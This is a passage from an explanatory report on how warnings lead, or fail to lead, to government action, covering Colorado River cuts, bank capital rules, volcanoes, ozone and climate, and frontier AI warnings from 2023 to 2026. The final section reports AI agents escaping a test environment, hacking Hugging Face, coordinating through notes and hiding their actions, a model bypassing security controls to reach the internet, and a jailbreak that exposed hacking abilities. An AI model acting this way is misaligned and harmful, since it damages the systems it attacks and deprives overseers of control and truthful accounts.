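Donors still tie very little of their money to warnings in advance. The Center for Global Development reports that 1.1 per cent of international crisis financing was pre-arranged in 2022, up from 0.5 per cent in 2017. That figure includes insurance and other products that pay after a disaster, so the share released on forecasts must be smaller. Pre-arranged finance reached a record $9.4 billion in 2024, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *The State of Pre-Arranged Financing for Disasters*, but low-income countries received less than 7 per cent of it.

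### Lake Mead's shortage tiers

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in seven American states. In 2007 the federal government set levels of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, at which it would cut deliveries to Arizona and Nevada. In 2019 the states added further contributions, including California's first. Each August, the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams, forecasts the lake's level on 1 January and applies any cuts and contributions set for that level for all of the next year.

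| Forecast level of Lake Mead (feet above sea level) | Arizona | Nevada | California | Total (acre-feet a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,075 to 1,090 | 192,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 1,050 to 1,075 | 512,000 | 21,000 | 0 | 533,000 |
| 1,045 to 1,050 | 592,000 | 25,000 | 0 | 617,000 |
| 1,025 to 1,045 | 640,000 | 27,000 | 200,000–350,000 | 867,000–1,017,000 |
| Below 1,025 | 720,000 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 1,100,000 |

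An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, enough for roughly three households for a year. The three states' full entitlement is 7.5 million acre-feet.

In August 2021 the forecast for Lake Mead fell below 1,075 feet for the first time. Because the rules had already set the cuts, Arizona lost 18 per cent of its entitlement the following January without a new negotiation or political decision. The cuts were deeper in 2023, then returned to the 2022 total of 533,000 acre-feet for 2024 to 2026.

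But the cuts were too small. In June 2022, the head of the bureau told the states to find another 2 to 4 million acre-feet of cuts within about 60 days, several times what the table required. The states missed the deadline, and the government did not impose the cuts. A year later, Arizona, California and Nevada agreed to save 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, mostly in return for federal money. A trigger can therefore produce a prompt but inadequate response, because negotiators choose its size years earlier and have reasons to keep it small.

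The yearly check was also slow. In August 2025, the bureau forecast a level of about 1,056 feet for January 2026 and used that forecast to set the mandatory cuts for 2026. By the following August, after a winter of very little snow, Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the reservoir upstream, had both hit record lows, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026).

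The old rules expire at the end of 2026, and the states have failed to agree on new ones. KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026) reports that they missed a federal deadline in February. Arizona, California and Nevada offered some cuts and wanted the four upstream states to share them. The upstream states replied that they already go without water when snowfall is low. In June, Scott Cameron, the bureau's acting head, said his department had proposed three compromises it thought all seven states could accept, but "turns out we were wrong", according to Colorado Politics' *With no 7-state deal, federal agency turns to 10-year Colorado River strategy* (2026).

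The government imposed its own plan on 21 August 2026. Under the rules for 2027 and 2028, the three downstream states must use 1.25 million acre-feet less each year, according to National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge*. That is more than the deepest cut in the old table. Arizona loses 27 per cent of its entitlement, Nevada 17 per cent and California 10 per cent. The upstream states face no mandatory cuts.

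The new plan is a weaker commitment in one respect. Under the old table, a farmer could look up what would happen at each level for almost 20 years. The new plan lasts until 2036 but sets only a range of cuts, up to 3 million acre-feet a year, and officials must write new rules within it every two years. Becky Mitchell, Colorado's negotiator, objected that this would mean almost constant renegotiation. The new plan does let officials respond to a drought worse than anyone planned for, which the old table did not allow.

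Nevada sued three days after the decision, and Arizona's water department joined the case in October. They want the government to redo the plan and spread the cuts more evenly, according to KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026). *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit* (Klepp, 2026) reports that the government asked for more time in early November. The cuts to Arizona's deliveries are due to begin on 1 January 2027, according to ABC15's *Arizona joins lawsuit over Colorado River water cuts*. Lake Mead was 27 per cent full in October 2026.

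### Prompt corrective action in American banking

In the 1980s, American regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover. Many took bigger risks and lost more, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with a law that created prompt corrective action, a system that ties regulators' duties to a bank's capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to.

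| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to raise capital; limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulators must impose stronger measures, such as a sale of shares or new managers |
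| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Regulators must normally take over the bank within 90 days |

Banks also have to pass tests that weight their assets by risk, and the worst result decides the category.

Banks increased their capital in the 1990s, and the economists Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found evidence that the new rules were partly responsible. The effect is hard to measure because the economy was also recovering. Few banks failed in the years that followed.

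The financial crisis of 2008 was a harder test. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that every bank that had failed since 2008 after going through the process for lack of capital had cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of assets, the losses were about as large as at failed banks that had never gone through it. The auditors' main explanation was that capital is a trailing indicator. A bank reports a loss only after its loans have gone bad, so by the time its capital falls below the threshold, the bank may be beyond rescue.

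The law did not achieve its stated aim of closing banks before they cost the insurance fund much. It may still have helped by stopping regulators from keeping insolvent banks open for years, as they had in the 1980s. It may also have led some banks to raise capital early to stay clear of the thresholds, but the audit could not count those banks.

### How triggers fail

A trigger works only if it measures the danger accurately. In 2015 Malawi bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency whose payments depend on a computer model of crop losses. The next drought left about 6.5 million people in need of food aid, but the model's estimate of the number affected was around 20,000, so Malawi was due nothing. Investigators found that the model was set up for a slower-growing maize than the one farmers had planted. The insurer corrected it and paid $8 million, months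 after the harvest had failed.

The World Bank's pandemic insurance failed for a different reason. Its terms for Ebola required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The large epidemic that began in the DRC in 2018 hardly crossed the border, so the insurance paid nothing. It paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in April 2020, more than two months after WHO declared an emergency. Investors had wanted strict terms because they would lose their money if those terms were met.

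A capital measure can miss a danger entirely, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank collapsed in March 2023 after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. It was still well capitalised on paper because accounting rules let it leave large losses on its bonds out of its capital.

People who would face the consequences of crossing a threshold also have a reason to keep the measure just short of it. In May 2008 a regulator allowed IndyMac, a Californian lender, to record $18 million of new capital as if it had arrived by the end of March, which kept the bank in the top category for capital. The bank failed in July and cost the deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion. The cluster of hunger assessments just below the IPC's 20 per cent line may be a milder example, though caution could also explain it.

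Officials can change how they count the water in a reservoir, even though nobody can fake its level. In 2022 the bureau kept 480,000 acre-feet in Lake Powell to protect the dam there. When it set the next year's cuts, it counted that water as if it were in Lake Mead. This put Mead's calculated level at about 1,048 feet, six or seven feet above the expected level and just high enough to spare California its first contribution. The bureau had a fair reason, since it did not want its own emergency measure to change the states' shares. But this accounting made the cuts smaller in a year when the river needed much larger ones.

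Governments can also change a rule once it becomes painful. European Union members had agreed to keep budget deficits below 3 per cent of national income or face penalties. When France and Germany both exceeded the limit, finance ministers suspended the procedure against them in November 2003, and two years later they loosened the rules. An advantage of the Bangladesh scheme is that money in a separate fund is harder to take back than a promise to act. The fund still needs refilling, so donors face the political decision again each time they set their budgets.

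A good warning measure changes before the harm occurs, is available often, and cannot be controlled by anyone who gains from the result. Some dangers have no such measure. River flow in Bangladesh meets these conditions, helped by decades of investment in forecasting. In a besieged city, surveyors cannot get in and the besieging army decides how much food arrives, so hunger there meets none of them. Armed conflict presents similar problems, and AI companies that write capability thresholds into their safety policies have to choose and test the measures themselves. In such cases a government can still agree in advance on who must meet, how soon and with what money, and let a panel judge severity, as the IPC does with famine.

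## Shocks, trusted messengers and ready remedies

Most warnings don't trigger a pre-agreed response, so what governments do depends on the politics of the moment. The best-known account of how governments come to act is the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon argued that a major change needs three things at the same time: officials recognise a problem, a workable policy is available, and political conditions favour the change, for instance because a new president has taken office. He called such a moment a "policy window" and thought it usually closes quickly.

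Specialists may work on a policy for years while nobody in power is interested, then look for a problem it could solve. American law on oil spills developed this way. Congress had argued about a comprehensive law for some 14 years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. Congress then drew on the earlier bills to write the Oil Pollution Act, which it passed in August 1990.

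Kingdon's account is easier to apply to the past than to the future. Once a law has passed, anyone can find a problem, a policy and a political opportunity that came before it. A fair test would have to judge a policy's readiness before anyone knew whether the government would adopt it.

### Why many disasters change little

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that moves a known problem up the political agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared how Congress reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, although hurricanes are more frequent. Birkland attributed this to an organised group of scientists and engineers who had proposals ready whenever an earthquake got Congress interested. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and discussion of them was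 mostly about relief.

In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland found that a disaster usually brings more attention but often little lasting change. Officials may hold hearings and write new plans without working out why the old measures failed.

Governments have responded very differently to nuclear accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to better operator training and a new industry inspection body, but no treaty. Very little radiation escaped, and the United States could fix the problems through its own rules. The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread fallout across Europe, and within five months governments had adopted two treaties, one on early notification of accidents and one on assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency, of which the Soviet Union was a member, had already published guidelines on both subjects. The Fukushima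 accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. This may be partly because the most obvious gaps in international law had been filled by then.

### What makes a warning of war persuasive

A warning is meant to prompt action before a disaster, so it matters whether it can persuade a government by itself. Christoph Meyer, a political scientist, became interested in this because commentators often say that leaders ignored good warnings. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), he suspected that these commentators exaggerated the quality of the warnings and underestimated how hard it is for leaders to know whom to believe.

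In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto studied warnings before conflicts including the Rwandan genocide of 1994 and the fighting in Ukraine in 2013–14. They also compared how warnings from insiders fared in the United States, Britain, Germany, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Their chapter on that comparison, *Inside-Up Warnings within States and International Organisations* (2019), explains that they chose these six because all had clearly committed themselves to preventing conflict. Less committed governments may be harder to persuade.

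A warning can contain up to three kinds of claim, according to *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (2019), another chapter of the book: what is likely to happen (a knowledge claim), why the recipient should care (a relevance claim), and how to respond (an action claim). A diplomat might report that militias are arming, add that refugees will cross an ally's border, and propose sending mediators. If a minister accepted only the first claim, the warning would have partly succeeded even if the government did nothing.

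The book's conclusion, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), finds that analysts did not clearly present most of their work on foreign countries as a warning. They hedged the alarming part heavily or left it inside a routine report. The minister who received the report lacked the hindsight that lets researchers searching the archives see which sentence mattered.

Meyer and colleagues identify six main influences on whether a warning persuades a government. Two concern the messengers: whether officials inside the government are able and credible, and whether a small group of respected outsiders is also raising the alarm. A third is how difficult the conflict is to diagnose. The other three are how much the government has at stake in the country, how many other issues are competing for its attention, and which policies it already favours. Competition for attention is related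 to crisis fatigue, which is not itself on the list.

A credible messenger was not always enough. *What Makes Individual Officials Persuasive Warners?* (2019), the book's chapter on Darfur in western Sudan, examines the warnings given in 2004 by Andrew Natsios, who ran the American aid agency, and Mukesh Kapila, the UN's top official in Sudan. Both persuaded some organisations more than others, and their influence changed over time. The chapter concludes that a warner may have to try repeatedly, find new channels and risk their career. Kapila had warned the UN privately for months before he compared Darfur to Rwanda in a BBC interview in March 2004, and he left his post soon afterwards.

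Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, advise warners to get to know the people they need to persuade and to fit the content and timing of the message to them. They add that an organisation without a credible proposal for action should concentrate on reporting well, because a poor proposal would damage its reputation. This differs somewhat from Kingdon's advice to have a policy ready, but experts can supply the facts while others work on the remedy.

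This research relies on case studies, and a source's credibility is hard to measure separately from its success. If historians call a source credible because ministers believed it, the explanation is circular. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) avoids part of the problem by scoring three things separately: whether the analysis was accurate and timely, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether leaders were receptive. A warning can then score well on the first two even if leaders were not receptive.

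### The American warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

In October 2021, President Joe Biden's advisers told him that Russia would probably attack Ukraine that winter. Their evidence included intercepted messages and satellite images of troop movements, according to The Brussels Times' *US warned of Russian invasion for months but EU dithered*. American officials made all three kinds of claim in their warning, describing what Russia was preparing, explaining the danger to Europe, and asking allies to plan sanctions and move forces. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, presented the assessment to NATO. LRT's *Only Brits and Balts were onboard* (2022) reports that, among the allies, only Britain and the Baltic states were convinced that a full invasion was coming.

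French and German officials remembered that the United States had been just as emphatic in 2003 about Iraqi weapons that did not exist. Some also noted that it had badly overestimated how long the Afghan government would survive the American withdrawal in 2021, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022). This looks like a false-alarm effect among governments, in which a mistake about one country and one danger made them doubt the same messenger about another.

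Iraq cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain had made the same mistake in 2003 but believed the warning in 2021. British agencies had their own sources on Russia, whereas other allies had to trust conclusions they could not check. When American officials briefed the EU in November 2021, it replied that its members would need to see the underlying information before making any joint decision, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Knowing Russia was going to invade Ukraine was not enough*. American officials were reluctant to risk exposing their sources.

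Many European officials had seen the troops and still thought an invasion unlikely. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, later said his services had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to be "monstrous" and thought Russia had other options. The cost was enormous, but President Vladimir Putin did not weigh it as French analysts would have. The Baltic states had been under Soviet rule until 1991 and needed less persuading that Moscow might use force.

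Outside experts were divided as well. André Härtel, of a Berlin think tank that advises the German government, urged policymakers in late November to take the possibility of a large-scale attack seriously. In mid-December, his colleague Dumitru Minzarari predicted military action but rated the risk of a large-scale conventional invasion as very small, so a German official who wanted reassurance could have found it in a credible source.

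Ukraine's leaders also had reason to resist the warnings. President Volodymyr Zelensky feared that mobilising would cause panic and drive money out of the country. His officials asked for proof and reportedly received none until the last four or five days before the invasion.

American officials published much more of their intelligence than usual to expose Russia's plans. Several predicted dates passed without an attack, including 16 February 2022, and critics used this to mock the later warnings. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* describes the fear of a "boy who cried wolf" problem. Russia invaded on 24 February, so the warnings were right about the invasion and off by about a week on the date. But American analysts were badly wrong to expect that Kyiv might fall within days.

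The allies could make some preparations without agreeing on how likely war was. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, proposed that the United States take diplomacy seriously and that the doubters, in return, take planning for sanctions and troop deployments seriously. This resembles preparing and then waiting, the cheapest option in the earlier cost-loss example. Britain began sending anti-tank missiles to Ukraine in January, and the planning helped governments agree on sanctions within days of the invasion.

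### Nevado del Ruiz and Pinatubo

Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in Colombia, and Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, erupted six years apart. The two cases show what can happen between a scientific warning and an evacuation. In both, scientists detected the danger weeks or months ahead and published maps of the areas at risk.

| | Nevado del Ruiz, 1985 | Pinatubo, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| First clear signs | November 1984, a year before | Early April, about ten weeks before |
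| Hazard map | 7 October, five weeks before | 23 May, about three weeks before |
| Public alert levels | None tied to evacuation | Five levels, from 13 May |
| Evacuation | No general evacuation of the town most at risk | In stages, with about 60,000 people gone before the largest eruption |
| Deaths | About 23,000 | About 300 in the eruption, and several hundred later from disease and mudflows |

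Colombia had more time and an earlier map, so lack of notice does not explain the difference. The map showed that mudflows could reach Armero, a town of about 29,000 people built on the deposits of earlier mudflows. A mudflow had killed around 1,000 people there in 1845. Newspapers printed the map, but many survivors later said they had never heard of it. A geologist at the agency that made the map recalled strong opposition from business interests, and some politicians accused the scientists of scaremongering.

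Ash fell on Armero on the afternoon of 13 November. Emergency officials discussed an evacuation, but the ash stopped and people heard on local radio that they should stay calm. The main eruption began shortly after 9 p.m. and melted part of the ice cap. The mudflow reached the town about two and a half hours later. The geologists had estimated in their October report that residents could leave Armero in two hours, so an immediate alarm might still have saved most of them.

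Barry Voight, an American volcanologist who examined the disaster, concluded in 1990 that the authorities had been unwilling to accept the political and economic damage of an early evacuation or a false alarm. He blamed a series of human errors more than a lack of technology. The government was also distracted, because guerrillas had seized the Supreme Court in Bogotá a week earlier and about 100 people had died in the siege. That may explain why officials in the capital were inattentive, but it doesn't explain inattention among local officials, who could see the ash.

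At Pinatubo, the Philippine volcanology institute and a team from the US Geological Survey gave officials a simple scale. Level 3 meant an eruption was possible within two weeks, level 4 meant one was possible within 24 hours, and level 5 meant one was under way. The scientists raised the alert to level 3 on 5 June, level 4 on 7 June and level 5 on 9 June. Officials evacuated a circle around the summit, widening it from 10 kilometres in April to 40 kilometres by 15 June, when the largest eruption came. The American military evacuated about 15,000 people from Clark Air Base on 10 June.

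The rules also required scientists to wait before lowering the alert, for as long as a week at level 4, in case the volcano had only paused. A similar rule in Colombia might have kept officials on alert when the ash stopped falling.

Many officials near Pinatubo were sceptical at first. The scientists showed them a film by the French volcanologists Maurice and Katia Krafft, with footage of mudflows and of fast clouds of hot gas and ash. The scientists later credited the film with convincing many doubters. The US Geological Survey estimates that the forecasts saved at least 5,000 lives and $250 million of property.

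The comparison has several weaknesses as evidence for alert levels. Pinatubo's signals grew steadily stronger in the last weeks, while Ruiz was quieter for much of the time between its September steam explosion and the disaster. The air base at Pinatubo gave the United States a direct interest in the forecast and the means to move its own people. Most importantly, the two cases are not independent, because the disaster at Ruiz was a focusing event that helped produce the successful warning in another country. It led the Americans to set up their volcano response team in 1986 and the Kraffts to make their film.

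### Ozone depletion and climate change

Governments have also responded differently to two global dangers that scientists repeatedly warned them about. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and in 1990 they agreed to end it.

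Warnings about climate change became more certain over time. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, said in 2001 that people had "likely" caused most of the recent warming. It changed this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence "unequivocal". Yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025.

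| | Ozone depletion | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes it | Fewer than two dozen companies made nearly all CFCs | Almost every business and household uses fossil fuels |
| Substitutes | Available for most sprays in the 1970s, and for other uses within a few years of the treaty | Costly in the 1990s; solar, wind and batteries are now cheap, but steel and aviation remain difficult |
| Visible harm | Satellite images of a "hole", and a clear link to skin cancer | Gradual warming, hard to separate from ordinary weather until recently |
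| Estimated cost to the United States of the first binding treaty | $21 billion | $325 billion |

The cost estimates come from a 2007 comparison by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who also reported that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer. By the cost-loss rule, joining was worthwhile if the scientists had more than a 0.6 per cent chance of being right. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gases, would have brought the United States only about $12 billion in benefits, so on these figures the country would have lost money by joining even if the science was certain.

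Those figures help explain American policy, but they are a poor guide to the value of preventing climate change. The benefits were small partly because Kyoto set no limits for developing countries and would hardly have slowed warming. More recent studies also estimate much greater damage from warming than the study Sunstein used.

CFC substitutes were not ready for the market when governments negotiated the ozone treaty. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had stopped most of its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them on the market in about five years if there were enough demand. The treaty created that demand. Similarly, German subsidies and Chinese mass production made solar panels cheap after 2000. A government that is waiting for a ready remedy may be able to help create one through its own policy.

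Countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of controlled ozone-depleting substances. According to the UN's 2022 assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. The outlook for the climate is much worse. The average global temperature in 2024 was about 1.55°C above its pre-industrial level, and the UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century. Its projections were above 3°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, so policy and cheaper technology have made some difference. The United States left the agreement in January 2026.

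Ozone and climate differ in the number of producers, the price of substitutes and the visibility of the harm, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences led to action, or whether something else did. The comparison of the two volcanoes has the same problem. People also tend to choose such pairs because the outcomes differ, which makes almost any other difference look like a cause. Leaded petrol is a counterexample to the idea that few producers, cheap substitutes and visible harm lead to prompt action. Only a few companies made the additive, doctors had warned about it since the 1920s and refiners had alternatives, but the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars did not stop until 2021.

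### Agreements that came before a disaster

The history of ozone protection suggests that governments can act before a disaster. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s, when the danger was still only a theory. On 22 March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer. British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole that May.

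Governments signed the Vienna Convention when the science looked less alarming than it had for years, so the level of the warning does not explain its timing either. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. Governments may have signed then because diplomats had been negotiating since 1982 and the text required no cuts.

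The discovery of the ozone hole may have influenced the Montreal Protocol two years later, since the hole was in the news and had worried the public. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that delegates deliberately left it out of the talks because nobody yet knew the cause. Scientists confirmed only after the signing that CFCs were responsible. The much stricter cuts of 1990 and 1992 followed that proof, so visible harm seems to have strengthened the agreement without prompting it.

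Governments have acted early in other cases too. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had put one there. In 1995, after a campaign by the Red Cross and others, governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. In the late 1990s governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on the "millennium bug", a fault that could have made computers misread dates after 1999. They had a fixed deadline and engineers who knew how to repair the software. Few serious failures followed, but countries that had spent much less also had little trouble, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary.

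Most of these measures required little of the people who had to agree to them. The Vienna Convention set no limits on CFCs, and hardly any army or industry depended on orbital bombs or blinding lasers. Companies that repaired their computers were mainly protecting themselves. The Montreal Protocol is harder to explain this way, because it imposed cuts on a profitable industry before scientists had proved the harm. DuPont had opposed regulation for a decade, but it accepted international limits in 1986, partly because it feared that American law would otherwise restrict it but not its foreign competitors.

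## Warnings about advanced AI and government responses, 2023 to 2026

Several companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) want any limits to apply to their competitors too, as DuPont did with CFCs. Their leaders have warned since 2023 that people could lose control of the technology, and by late 2026 a British government institute was giving the same warning. Governments mostly responded with statements, new committees and voluntary agreements. Binding rules came mainly from the European Union and a few American states, which had written most of them before the gravest warnings.

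### From Bletchley to the American reversal

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. All three had met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that month. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalls that the pace of development was "surprising even to them".

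Governments reacted within about five months. On 30 October, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In early November, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak also announced a government institute to test advanced models. Of these measures, only Biden's order imposed requirements on companies, and it lasted less than 15 months.

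Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. Britain changed its tone a few weeks later, when Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said, "We reject the doomsayers and the pessimists" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He added that the institute's scientists would still study how AI could undermine human control. The Labour Party had promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models, but its government had introduced no bill by December 2025, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

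The institute's own reports were still fairly calm that month. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stressed that safeguards were improving. Testers had found a general way around one model's safety rules in minutes, but needed several hours for a later model. The institute had also found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. It made no policy recommendations.

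### A voluntary order and a sudden ban

Warnings became more urgent in 2026. In February the AI researcher Stuart Russell described "flashing warning signals" from models that behaved dangerously in tests, according to The Straits Times' *AI triggering ‘flashing warning signals’, researcher says*. In June Anthropic called for laboratories, including its own, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. The slowdown would be needed in case models began building their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a more capable one.

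Trump planned to sign an order on frontier AI on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony after an overnight campaign by technology figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former adviser David Sacks, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). He signed a milder version on 2 June, more than 16 months after revoking Biden's AI order. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The draft had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

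Ten days later the government took a much more forceful step when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic switched them off for its customers. A government partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had reported a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards that exposed the hacking abilities of the more restricted Mythos. Gold (2026) adds in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model to approved partners.

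The government lifted the ban on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on standards and report malicious use, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. The ban shows that the administration could stop a frontier model within days under existing export law. Its effect on safety is less clear, since Anthropic said that the jailbreak was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models in war, which may have made officials more willing to act against it.

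### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. They left notes for one another and tried to hide what they had done, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three companies' systems during tests, after a configuration error gave it internet access.

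The attack was a focusing event because it turned a danger that researchers had described for years into a crime with a named victim. But no government introduced a binding rule in the weeks that followed. In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the American government to develop the means to control the pace of progress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In Britain, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask whether companies had to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*).

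Warnings from inside the companies followed within days. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10 per cent. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, accepted that AI posed risks to national security and pointed out that he had given the AI minister a seat at the Cabinet table.

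Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement, and nobody can check it against past cases. But under the cost-loss rule, even a probability far below 10 per cent would justify spending a very large sum on a safety measure that could prevent the outcome. It is harder to determine which measure would work, and Hubinger said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent system safe.

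### Amodei's essay and the American reply

On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. According to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and asked for an exemption from competition law so that laboratories could coordinate on safety. Altman and Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, said they agreed.

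The replies came within two days. On 13 September, Trump said that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. The next day he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that emergency legislation would make the United States lose the race to China and that companies should take the lead on safety. Sacks, by then co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him telling them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

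Sacks was partly right. Although no law required it to, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models that month, after one of them bypassed security controls to reach the internet. But companies that slow down together face a legal risk that a company acting alone does not. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' support for slowing down was an illegal agreement among competitors.

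Critics also questioned the companies' motives. Sacks said they feared lawsuits over damaging cyberattacks, and Vice President JD Vance compared their requests for regulation to a Trojan horse. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) connects talk of an "intelligence explosion" with the AI boom and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in November at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors may well take a warning about powerful AI as a sign of future profit. But Altman said he would delay OpenAI's own share sale until at least 2027 over safety concerns, and Coxon had given up his job. A commercial motive is a good reason to look for evidence from people without a financial stake.

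Other governments responded mainly with a declaration. On 21 September, 22 leaders endorsed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which calls for companies to test models before release and for countries to share reports of serious incidents. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia and the president of the European Commission, but not the leaders of the United States, China, Britain or France. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that would bring governments together when AI crosses capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement specifies no thresholds and is not binding.

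On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord. The companies promised to monitor their models, stop them from hacking systems by accident, hire outside auditors and have a board committee at each company oversee the results. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares the accord to the voluntary commitments Biden obtained in 2023. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to put the promises into law.

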